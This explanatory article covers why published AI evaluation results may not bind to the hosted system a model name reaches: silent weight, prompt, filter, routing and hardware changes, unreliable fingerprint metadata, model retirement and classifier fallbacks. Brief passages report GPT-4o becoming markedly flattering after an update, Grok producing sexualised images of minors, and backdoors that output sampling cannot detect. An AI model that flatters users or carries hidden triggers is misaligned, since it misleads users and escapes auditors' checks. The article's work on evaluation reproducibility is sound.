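# Auditing and replicating AI evaluations when a model's public name does not identify the system tested

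## What does a reported AI evaluation refer to?

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves. It consists of a set of questions, tasks or requests, a rule for scoring the responses, and a result. Developers publish results when they release a model, outside groups run their own tests, and customers and regulators use both to judge what a system can do and how safe it is. Published results nearly always refer to the system by a public name, such as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6. Many of the best-known models run only on their developers' servers, so a reader has only the name and cannot download the model to inspect it. The reader sends a request containing that name through an application programming interface (API, the channel by which outside software reaches the provider's servers) and receives whatever comes back.

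*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) splits a claim such as "model M refuses 90% of these harmful requests" into two assertions. The substantive assertion is that the testers sent the requests to some system and it refused 90% of them. The referential assertion is that people who use the name M in the situations for which the claim is meant reach that same system. The substantive assertion can be true while the referential one is false. For example, the testers might correctly measure a 90% refusal rate in March, and the provider might then loosen a filter in April. The March finding is still true of the March system, but anyone who relies on it in May is relying on a fact about a system that the name no longer reaches. If the refusal rate is lower in May, an outsider can't tell from that whether the March test was flawed or the system changed.

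### The layers of a configuration

A hosted model includes weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and other parts that the provider adds. These are a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text), tools, document retrieval, misuse filters, settings that control how output words are selected, serving software, hardware, and routing that assigns requests to machines. "Configuration" here means all of these together, including the weights, so far as they can affect the behaviour under test. Providers change the parts on their own schedules, often without changing the model's name.

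A provider can change a model's weights without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, then withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the name stayed the same throughout. A provider can also quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and money. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that rounding to 4 bits changed 6.37% of the verdicts of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, when it had to pick the better of two answers.

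Other layers of a system can change its score while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in the spring of 2026, all in the company's coding product and its sister products. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers. It then introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Finally, it added a line to the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100. That line turned out to lower the score on one evaluation by 3%. None of these changes affected the API, so someone who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in early April and someone who used it in Claude Code that same day were using different configurations under the same model name.

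A refusal rate depends at least as much on filters as on the model itself. A classifier that blocks requests before they reach the model raises the rate, just as retraining the model to refuse more often would, and the provider can adjust the classifier's threshold in an afternoon.

With agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks, a large share of the score comes from the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it from step to step. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* puts the effect of switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a test built on real software bugs, at up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Whether the scaffold belongs to the configuration depends on who supplies it. If the provider does, as with Claude Code, it is part of what the product name covers. If the tester does, it belongs to the test method, along with the wording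 of the questions and the machine on which the agent works. (That machine matters too. Anthropic, which ran the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, notes that a momentary spike in memory can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded.)

Epoch AI ran several open models through many hosting companies and found that some cut responses off below the length they advertised. In one case, the intermediary that relayed requests did not pass the reasoning-effort setting to the host, so a model scored the same at all three effort levels. A gap between two scores can also be due to chance. When Epoch AI varied only the prompt wording and sampling settings for one open model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain with so few questions.

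Routing and hardware can give two users different configurations at the same moment. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, reports that the company sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, and because the routing was "sticky", a user sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. Anthropic also serves its models on three families of chips. On one of them, a compiler bug sometimes excluded the most probable next word, but only when the machine was processing certain numbers of requests together.

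### When a name fixes a system

Ristea and Mavroudis give the missing property a formal definition. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of identifiers, such as model names, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of configurations that matter for the kind of claim at hand. A resolution is a mapping

$$r:\ \mathcal{I}\rightarrow\mathcal{S}\cup\{\bot\}$$

which takes each identifier to a configuration, or to $\bot$ if the identifier leads nowhere. Since the outcome can depend on the circumstances, write $r(i;c)$ for what identifier $i$ leads to in circumstances $c$: a particular time, place, account or request path. The context $C$ is the whole range of circumstances for which someone means to use the claim. Then

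$$\text{stable}(r,i,C)\ \text{ holds if there is one } s \text{ such that } r(i;c)=s \text{ for every } c\in C.$$

This property is called referential stability. A claim about the system named $i$ is bound over $C$ if $\text{stable}(r,i,C)$ holds and $r(i)\neq\bot$; otherwise it is unbound. The second condition excludes names that are stable but identify no system, such as a retired model name that returns an error to everybody.

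Whether a model name refers to a stable configuration depends on the name, how it is resolved, and the context. The same name may lead to one configuration for one account during one afternoon and to a dozen across a year. An evaluator who writes only "we tested M" leaves the context $C$ unspecified, and readers will assume the result applies more broadly than the test supports.

The definition also leaves someone to decide which differences between configurations are material. It requires the same configuration throughout, but Ristea and Mavroudis call a name unstable when it leads to more than one *materially* different configuration. Replacing a burnt-out chip with an identical one is presumably immaterial to almost any claim, but rounding the weights to 4 bits may be material.

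Other parts of computing have solved similar problems in different ways. A file hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, so in practice any change to the file produces a different string. The link between hash and file therefore doesn't depend on anyone maintaining it. Git, which most programmers use to store successive versions of their code, identifies each saved version by such a hash. It also lets people attach a readable tag, for example to mark a release, but the tag stays in place only by convention, since its owner can move or delete it. A digital object identifier (DOI), the string that publishers attach to journal articles, depends on an institution. A central registry maps the DOI to the article's current location, and contracts require the registry's members to maintain that mapping.

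Public model names resemble Git branches and tags more than commit hashes. An alias is like a branch because the provider may point it to a newer version at any time. A dated snapshot such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is more like a tag. The provider presents it as fixed, but outsiders cannot check this. The backend identifier that OpenAI has returned with some responses does not resolve the problem, since Ristea and Mavroudis saw at least 37 different values under every name they monitored. The closest equivalent to a hash for a running service would be attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software and data it ran.

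### Three tasks that depend on the link

Replication is the simplest case. Suppose a research group reports a refusal rate for M, and another group sends the same requests to M and gets a different rate. If M refers to the same system throughout, either the original finding is wrong or the two groups measured differently, and they can investigate which. If the name can refer to different systems over time, the system may also have changed between the tests, and the two sets of results cannot rule this out.

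An auditor certifies a system after testing it at one time, and the certificate is supposed to hold until something changes. Auditors often test a version from before the public release, so the certificate also has to carry over to the released version. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before release that the European Union's code of practice suggests for most evaluations. Giving auditors more time makes the audit more thorough but also makes it more likely that they test a version the public never gets. After release, the auditor needs to check whether the system in service is the certified one. If the same name can refer to different versions over time, the only safe substitutes for this check are to repeat the audit on a schedule,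 whether or not anything has changed, or to treat every later use as use of an uncertified system.

The last task is to apply a result from one host to another. Many companies serve the same open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download), and some closed models are available through a second provider, as OpenAI's are through Microsoft's Azure. A customer of the second host would like to rely on tests run on the first. But even at the same moment, the two hosts can run different systems under the same name, because one has quantized the weights or added its own filter.

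### Why identical requests can get different answers

Deciding whether two configurations are the same requires first knowing how much a single configuration's answers vary, which is more than most people expect.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. As Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out, the usual way to turn the logits $z_i$ into probabilities is

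$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. The serving software then draws the next token at random with these probabilities. If two tokens compete with logits 2 and 1, the favourite has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero its probability approaches certainty, and in practice "temperature zero" means that the software always takes the top token. Log probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities at temperature 1, and some APIs return a few of them with each token.

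A hosted model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, where its output should in theory be deterministic. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models on eight tasks ten times with deterministic settings, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

The cause starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000; but 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) showed that the order changes mostly because of batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the software picks a different order of addition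 depending on how many there are. That number depends on how busy the server is, which no individual user can see or control. The common explanation, that the thousands of parallel units in a graphics chip finish in random order and so add in random order, is mostly wrong, because repeating the same multiplication on the same chip gives the same bits every time.

The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the wording diverged further after that. When the lab made the software add numbers in the same order regardless of how requests were batched, all 1,000 answers were identical.

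Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran open models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one example, the model chose "know" as the next token in one run, at 49.75% against 43.91% for "have", but chose "have" in another, at 46.65% against 46.64%. In a model that reasons at length before answering, one changed token can lead to a different line of reasoning. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, accuracy across the twelve set-ups had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points with the usual 16-bit arithmetic and zero with 32-bit arithmetic. AIME has only thirty problems; on the larger MATH500, the 16-bit standard deviation was about 1 point. At temperatures above zero, rounding differences still affect the probabilities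 from which tokens are drawn, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that they mainly disturb tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

Providers could remove much of this variation. Doing so used to slow serving a great deal, but the slowdown has been shrinking. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that makes a request's output independent of its batch and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, while the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Those modes also don't remove all the variation. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as deterministic only if, with the model and deployment fixed, the same prompt and random state give bit-for-bit identical logits however the server schedules the work. On one of the two small models tested, both programs' deterministic modes failed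 to meet this definition under every kind of variation tried.

Xin and colleagues' notation for an output, with one term specific to their method omitted, is $y=F(x,s;M,D;B)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the random seed, $M$ the model, $D$ the deployment and $B$ the state of the batch. The model and the deployment make up the configuration, while the state of the batch is a circumstance that can change from one request to the next. With ordinary serving software, a hosted configuration therefore has a distribution of answers to a prompt, and comparing two configurations requires comparing their distributions.

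### Three standards of sameness

Whether the system reached today is "the same" as the one in the evaluation depends on the standard used. The strictest standard requires identical files and settings: the same weights to the last bit, and the same system prompt, filters, software and hardware. A looser one requires identical output distributions, meaning that for every prompt the two systems give each possible response with the same probability. Chauvin and colleagues adopt this standard from earlier work and write it as $P=Q$. The loosest requires only that the measured property have the same value, within some margin. M meets this standard if it refused 90% of the requests in March and refuses 90% in May.

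Xin and colleagues found that server load alone can change many of a model's responses while barely changing its accuracy. They served one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with standard software at temperature zero and gave it the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark three times. They changed only the number of problems sent at once, which was 8, 64 or all 1,319. Across the three runs, the text of the response differed on 790 problems and the final answer differed on 33. Accuracy was 93.7%, 93.9% and 94.0%.

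Judged by its files and settings, this was one system throughout. But its output distribution shifted with the load, so identical files don't guarantee identical distributions unless the traffic is alike too. The claim "this model solves about 94% of GSM8K" still held, because it depends only on getting the same measured value. A replicator who required matching text would have rejected a sound result 790 times.

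An average can stay the same while results on individual items change, so a matching average does not establish a claim about particular items. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) shows this for a model and its quantized copy. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of questions that both get right, $p_{10}$ the share that only the original gets right and $p_{01}$ the share that only the copy gets right. The original's accuracy is $p_{11}+p_{10}$ and the copy's is $p_{11}+p_{01}$. The two are equal whenever $p_{10}=p_{01}$, even if both shares are large. In *The Vulnerability Window*, 6.37% of the 4-bit judge's verdicts changed, but its accuracy moved by only 0.07 percentage points because 94 verdicts flipped in one direction and 96 in the other. Similarly, M could still refuse 90% of a list of harmful requests but refuse different requests from before. That may not matter for a headline rate, but it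 matters a great deal if one of the newly answered requests asks for help with a nerve agent.

The loosest standard also requires more data than it seems to. Two systems that perform differently may still get similar scores on a short test, because it has too few items to tell them apart. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calls for evaluators to state a margin in advance and check that they have enough items for it. In one of its examples, a claim of equality within 2 percentage points would have required 2,730 items, even assuming no true difference. Equality on one property also doesn't establish equality on any other. For example, a re-hosted model that matches the original on mathematics may no longer refuse requests that the original refused.

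Some claims require identical files. An auditor who wants to rule out a backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a rare trigger) cannot do so by comparing outputs, because no practical sample of prompts is likely to contain the trigger.

### What a tester can see

A tester's access determines which of these standards they can check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations. Evaluators with this access can send inputs and read outputs, but cannot see the weights or the computation. They can remeasure a refusal rate and compare output samples, but cannot inspect a file. Charnock and colleagues describe two higher levels of access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log probabilities, logits or safety filter verdicts, and may allow testers to train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets testers examine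 the model's internal states in full.

The boundaries are not firm. Log probabilities count as grey-box in this scheme, yet Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, return them to anyone who asks. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" in a second sense, to mean access to the deployment without the model: server logs, the system prompts in force, and records of tool calls. This second kind of access is often more useful for tying a result to a configuration, because several of the layers that change most easily leave traces in the deployment and not in the weights.

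Charnock and colleagues separate information from access, and grade the information a developer might disclose about a deployment. The system prompt, tools and model's permissions are at the minimal level, sampling settings at the next, and the scaffold's design at the most comprehensive. They grade details of safety filters on a separate scale. No level includes hardware, serving software or routing, so an evaluator could have white-box access and all the listed information and still not know which machines served the public in a given week.

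## Do version names and provider metadata fix the system that answers?

To identify the system that answered, an outside tester has the name they requested, the date, and any information the provider returns with the response. The identifiers, from least to most specific, are the product name, the alias, the dated snapshot, the name in the response's model field and, on one of OpenAI's interfaces, a fingerprint string for the server's setup. The provider promises something different for each, and the tester mostly has to trust that the provider keeps these promises.

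### Product names

A product name such as ChatGPT or Claude Code refers to a changing set of models and settings. OpenAI tunes thinking time separately for each model in ChatGPT and, according to its *Model Release Notes*, will keep adjusting it. The same setting may therefore produce different amounts of reasoning in March and June.

Users can usually see a model's name in a menu, and sometimes the version number of the software around it, which is worth recording. With version 2.1.101 of Claude Code, Anthropic fixed a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. A tester who recorded the version number can tell whether a run came before or after that fix, which the label "Opus 4.6 in Claude Code" doesn't show.

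In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o, which had this kind of name, had become flattering. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, OpenAI later explained that a training update had given too much weight to users' short-term approval. Ristea and Mavroudis write that the episode invalidated earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning, which seems too strong by their own definitions. An evaluation from the week before was still true of the system it had tested, but it had become unbound, and the rollback may have made it usable again. Their account concerns ChatGPT and doesn't establish that any dated API snapshot changed.

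Ristea and Mavroudis give a second case, in which not knowing the version mattered to regulators. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. They say it is still unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy. Anyone who wants to check whether the remedy worked needs to know both.

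### Aliases

With an alias, the provider promises the current version and nothing more. OpenAI's chat-latest, for instance, points to the latest model that paying ChatGPT users get. OpenAI moved it on 7 October 2026, and recommends that developers use the GPT-6 models for production work instead. (Confusingly, the same notice calls chat-latest a "snapshot".)

A reader interpreting an old result reported under an alias needs to know when the alias moved to a different snapshot. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked when gpt-4o had begun to point to gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and a reply offered a table of aliases and their snapshots. Such a table goes out of date when the provider next moves an alias, and without dates it can't show which snapshot an older paper tested.

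DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, publishes the dates of its model changes. According to its *Change Log*, the name deepseek-chat referred to at least ten different models between May 2024 and April 2026. A change in March 2025 raised the score on AIME mathematics problems from 39.6 to 59.4. If a deepseek-chat test is dated, a reader can use the log to identify at least the announced version tested, but an undated result could have come from any of these models.

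A model name that includes a version number can still refer to different models over time. Unchanged code calling deepseek-v4-flash reached three different models in less than five months. DeepSeek introduced deepseek-v4-flash on 24 April 2026. On 31 July it put a new version behind the name, keeping the architecture and size but redoing the later stages of training. On 10 September it retired V4 Flash and began sending requests for the old name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents, DeepSeek reported scores of 82.7 for the July model and 90.6 for the September one.

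V4.1 Flash also got its own name, deepseek-flash, but DeepSeek changed the model behind that name too. It switched to an updated model on 17 October, and the published score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert questions, rose from 36.8 to 42.6.

DeepSeek planned a similar redirection for its larger model, V4 Pro. In its launch notice of 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 04:00 UTC on 14 September every request for deepseek-v4-pro would go to V4.1 Flash until V4.1 Pro was ready. According to its change log, the company later decided "in response to user demand" to keep V4 Pro running. Anyone who relied on the launch notice alone would wrongly attribute late-September results for deepseek-v4-pro to V4.1 Flash. Later readers therefore need a log of the changes a provider actually made, as well as its announcements.

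DeepSeek justified the plan partly by saying that V4.1 Flash did better than V4 Pro in several parties' tests. That may be a good reason for a customer to accept the switch, but it doesn't help someone who has a safety result for V4 Pro.

### Dated snapshots

A snapshot is supposed to keep a model name tied to one version. On its documentation page *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promises that developers can use snapshots to lock in a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". Anthropic's promise is narrower. The programmer Simon Willison recalls in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that the company has emphasised that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number.

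If both companies keep these promises, a tester is protected against retraining under a constant name. Anthropic's promise still allows changes to everything around the weights. OpenAI's is broader because it covers behaviour, but vaguer because OpenAI doesn't define how much variation still counts as "consistent". Neither promise comes with a hash or any other way for a user to verify it. Dated names also aren't always available. In September 2026, the only identifier OpenAI listed under GPT-6 Astra's snapshots was the undated gpt-6-astra.

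Willison's post describes a faulty update to the serving software that degraded some of Opus 4.1's responses for 56.5 hours in August 2025, while Anthropic's promise about weights was in force. Anthropic's fuller account of that summer describes an error that began on the same date on servers using Google's TPU chips. These servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that hardly fit the text, so a reply to an English question might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The error affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

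Customers who reached the same models through Amazon or Google didn't have this problem. The routing error during the same weeks also varied by seller. At its worst it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but the share was never more than 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two groups could have tested "Sonnet 4" through different sellers on the same afternoon and correctly reported different error rates on a coding task.

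Anthropic attributes all of this to bugs and says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. There's no particular reason to doubt that, but a provider can only report the changes it knows about. Anthropic's evaluations missed the 2025 faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In April 2026 the company tested its word-limit instruction for Claude Code for several weeks and saw no regression. It found the 3% drop only later, with a wider set of evaluations. If an auditor asks whether anything has changed since the audit, the provider may honestly say no and be mistaken.

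Users' impressions are not much better as evidence, since complaints that a model has become worse are common and often unfounded. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), the best-known early attempt to measure such a change, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found sharp drops on some tasks. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost ability, but critics objected that the drops showed changed behaviour and not necessarily lost capability. For example, the original test of recognising prime numbers contained only primes, so a model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime" would fall from a very high score to a very low one, even if it couldn't tell primes from other numbers in either month.

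### The model field

Some identifiers come back with the response. The simplest is the model field, which OpenAI's API reference, *Chat*, defines as the model used for the completion. If a tester requests an alias and the field contains a dated name, the tester learns which snapshot the provider reports having used. Recording the field is easy and removes most of the uncertainty about which snapshot an alias pointed to on a given day.

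The provider's software writes the model name returned with a response, and nothing connects that name to the weights in the machine's memory. If a request is redirected to another model, the provider decides whether the response gives the old name or the new one. The name also doesn't cover filters, hidden instructions or hardware.

Other fields give some information about how a request was handled. OpenAI's service_tier field gives the processing mode used to serve the request, which can differ from the mode the user asked for. Claude's fallback fields mark responses in which another model took over a declined request. Even these fields can be less specific than they appear. For example, when a user asks OpenAI for "fast" processing, the response is labelled "priority".

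### OpenAI's fingerprint string

OpenAI's system_fingerprint is the most ambitious metadata field. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), in which OpenAI introduced the field, defined it as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings on the company's servers. The string would change if the user altered the request's parameters or if OpenAI updated the numerical configuration of its servers, which might happen "a few times a year". A new string was meant to warn developers that outputs might differ.

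Responses with the same fingerprint were not guaranteed to have the same text. In OpenAI's own demonstration, five requests for a news item about Mars, all at temperature zero and with the same seed, returned the same fingerprint but four different texts. Developers also noticed that one model could return more than one fingerprint. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a forum user describes sending four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo and getting one fingerprint three times and another once. The snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 returned the same two fingerprints in the same proportions.

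Ristea and Mavroudis measured this on a much larger scale. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names, 11,600 for each. They sent batches of 100 identical requests, with a fixed prompt, a fixed seed and temperature zero, from a single US account at a stable network address. Since they varied only the time, any variation in the fingerprint had to come from OpenAI's side.

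| Name requested | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

A short calculation shows what these numbers mean for someone who uses the field as OpenAI advised. Let $p_i$ be the share of a name's responses that carry string $i$. If a tester picks two of those responses at random, the chance that their strings match is

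$$\sum_i p_i^2\ \le\ p_{\max}\sum_i p_i\ =\ p_{\max}$$

because no share is larger than the largest one, $p_{\max}$, and the shares add up to 1. For gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the steadiest name, the chance of a match is therefore at most 18.8%, and for gpt-4.1 it is at most 7.2%. A tester who compared one stored fingerprint with a new one would see a "change" at least four times in five, whether or not anything important had changed. Such an alarm is useless, and Ristea and Mavroudis are right to rule the field out as a stable reference for evaluation claims.

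They also conclude, more strongly, that the figures undermine the assumption that a dated name leads to a consistent serving configuration. Whether this follows depends on what the string encodes, which OpenAI has not published in any detail. If the string differs between groups of machines, or changes with each minor build of the serving software, then 129 strings could come from machines that all run the same weights and behave alike. These would be different configurations under the strictest standard of sameness, but Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable when it leads to *materially* different ones, and a count of strings can't establish that.

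The study shows that the identifier is unusable, but not that the models changed. Showing that would require sorting the responses by fingerprint and checking whether they differ more between fingerprints than within one, ideally with log probabilities, which reveal smaller differences than text does. The study reports no such comparison, and its later discussion of behavioural tests treats the variation as noise that a good test must tolerate "without treating as evidence of model change".

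The published counts also pool the whole two months, so they don't show whether a hundred strings were in use all the time or a few strings replaced one another every day. That difference would matter a great deal to a replicator. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which settings affect the string, so even a tester who got the same one twice couldn't conclude that, for example, the misuse filter was unchanged.

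The strings do contain some information, as the overlaps between names show. The alias gpt-4o and the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 had 121 strings in common, which is 88.3% of the alias's strings and 94.0% of the snapshot's. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which listed that snapshot as the alias's target at the time. By contrast, gpt-4o-2024-05-13 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 shared no strings with any other name in the study. Different snapshots should share some strings if the strings depend only on hardware, so the strings probably also reflect the model version. Someone with a large enough collection of strings could have used them to infer which snapshot an alias pointed to.

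The overlap for GPT-4.1 is harder to interpret. The alias and its snapshot shared 156 strings, which is 95.7% of the snapshot's strings but only 70.0% of the alias's. The 67 strings that appeared only under the alias may all be rare ones that the snapshot's requests happened to miss, since the percentages count rare and common strings equally. But if both names use the same servers in the same way, it is a little surprising that the same number of requests returned 223 strings for the alias and 163 for the snapshot. OpenAI may route requests for the two names differently even when both lead to the same model.

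OpenAI is now phasing out the system_fingerprint field. As of September 2026, its API reference marked the field as deprecated, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion* gives the same status to the accompanying seed parameter. The newer Responses interface, which OpenAI recommends for new projects, doesn't return a fingerprint. The documentation is inconsistent, since in June 2026 OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide still advised developers to watch the fingerprint for signs of changes on OpenAI's side. The field was a poor identifier, but OpenAI has not replaced it with a better one, so users of the newer interface know less about the serving setup than users of the old one did.

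### What retirement does to old results

Every hosted model eventually goes out of service, and then nobody outside the company can rerun an evaluation of it. Only the outputs remain, if anyone saved them. In October 2026 someone asked on OpenAI's developer forum for archived outputs, logs and benchmark data from GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613, a snapshot from 2023. A researcher with saved responses can still apply a new scoring rule to them or check the old one for mistakes, but can't ask the model a new question.

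A provider can either let the old name return an error or redirect it to a newer model. A redirect is more convenient for most customers because their software keeps working, but an error is much better for replication because a group knows at once that it can't repeat the test. A group that called deepseek-v4-flash in late September 2026 got fluent answers from a different model, and would learn this only from the change log or from a model field that showed the change.

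A model can also be retired at different times for different users. OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but keep it in the API for the time being. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular purposes) until 3 April. In March, then, an ordinary subscriber could not use GPT-4o in ChatGPT, a business customer's employee could use it there only inside custom GPTs, and a programmer could choose from three dated snapshots in the API.

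For its API, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Software can also read a model's shutdown date from the API's list of models. OpenAI doesn't always give the notice it promises. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that the remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1 would close on 14 January 2027, and it cited no safety or compliance concern in the notice.

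The closure will also make it impossible to repeat the fingerprint study exactly. The study's oldest snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and its other dated names close in January. OpenAI announced the October shutdown on 22 April, while Ristea and Mavroudis were still collecting data.

It is also not always clear what happens to an alias when its snapshot shuts down. In *Clarification needed*, another forum thread, a developer asked whether gpt-5-mini would keep working after gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 shut down, and which model it would then reach. OpenAI's list of retirements included only the dated name in August 2026, but by November it included both names with the same shutdown date.

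OpenAI recommends a replacement for each retired model, but this doesn't imply that old results apply to the replacement. Its recommendation for gpt-5-2025-08-07 has changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to GPT-6.1 Sol, all before the old model's shutdown date of 11 December 2026. OpenAI tells customers to send representative requests to both models and compare the outputs before they switch. An evaluator should do the same while both are still running, because this is the last chance to measure how far their results differ. Some developers may be able to keep access to the old model after the shutdown by buying dedicated capacity, but OpenAI offers this "in some cases" and through its sales team, so an independent replicator can't count on it.

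DeepSeek gives less reliable notice. It gave three months' notice for the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner, but it retired V4 Flash on the day it announced the successor, and its abandoned plan for V4 Pro would have given users four days. However, DeepSeek also publishes weights. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) lists the August version of V4 Pro as available for download from 13 August under that dated name, while customers of DeepSeek's own API could request only deepseek-v4-pro. Someone who tested the downloaded file can therefore cite a more exact identifier than someone who used the API, and can keep the file after DeepSeek retires the model. The file preserves only the weights, though, and DeepSeek has been adding other components to its hosted service. Since 13 November 2026, developers who call deepseek-flash can switch on DeepSeek's own web search, page reading and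 safety check, which run on the company's servers.

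## When does the tested system differ from the one the public gets?

A provider can publish a score for one configuration and sell another. Sometimes the two share weights and differ only in their filters, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Sometimes the weights differ, because the provider tested an early or specially tuned version and released a different one under the same name.

### One set of weights under two names

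On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend critical software, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, describes them as two configurations of the same model, with identical weights. Fable 5 runs with extra classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests on restricted topics. At launch these topics were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). For cybersecurity, a probe checks the model's internal activations on all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block it.

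The response to a blocked request depends on how the user reached the model. The web, desktop and mobile apps automatically send the request to the most recent Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) and tell the user. The API refuses by default, though a developer can arrange for another model to retry the request. Some other Claude interfaces always switch models and record the switch as a separate event in the session. The same model name therefore covered at least two configurations on the first day. Opus 4.8 answered a flagged chemistry question in an app, while the API refused it by default.

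In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. That figure describes ordinary use, but benchmarks contain much more of the material the classifiers are meant to detect. In Anthropic's tests, the cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Even on the more general Terminal-Bench 2.1, 20.9% of trials fell back to Opus 4.8.

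The Terminal-Bench results show how hard it is to predict a blended score. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. If the fallback had simply replaced a random fifth of Mythos 5's attempts with typical Opus attempts, Fable 5 should have scored about

$$0.791\times 88.0+0.209\times 82.7\approx 86.9.$$

It scored 2.6 points less. Some of that difference may be chance, since the test has only 89 tasks. But the classifiers don't flag tasks at random, and the flagged ones may be harder than average for both models. Opus 4.8 also had to take over work that another model had begun, which may have lowered the score. The published averages don't show how much each of these contributed, so the only way to get the combined system's score is to run it.

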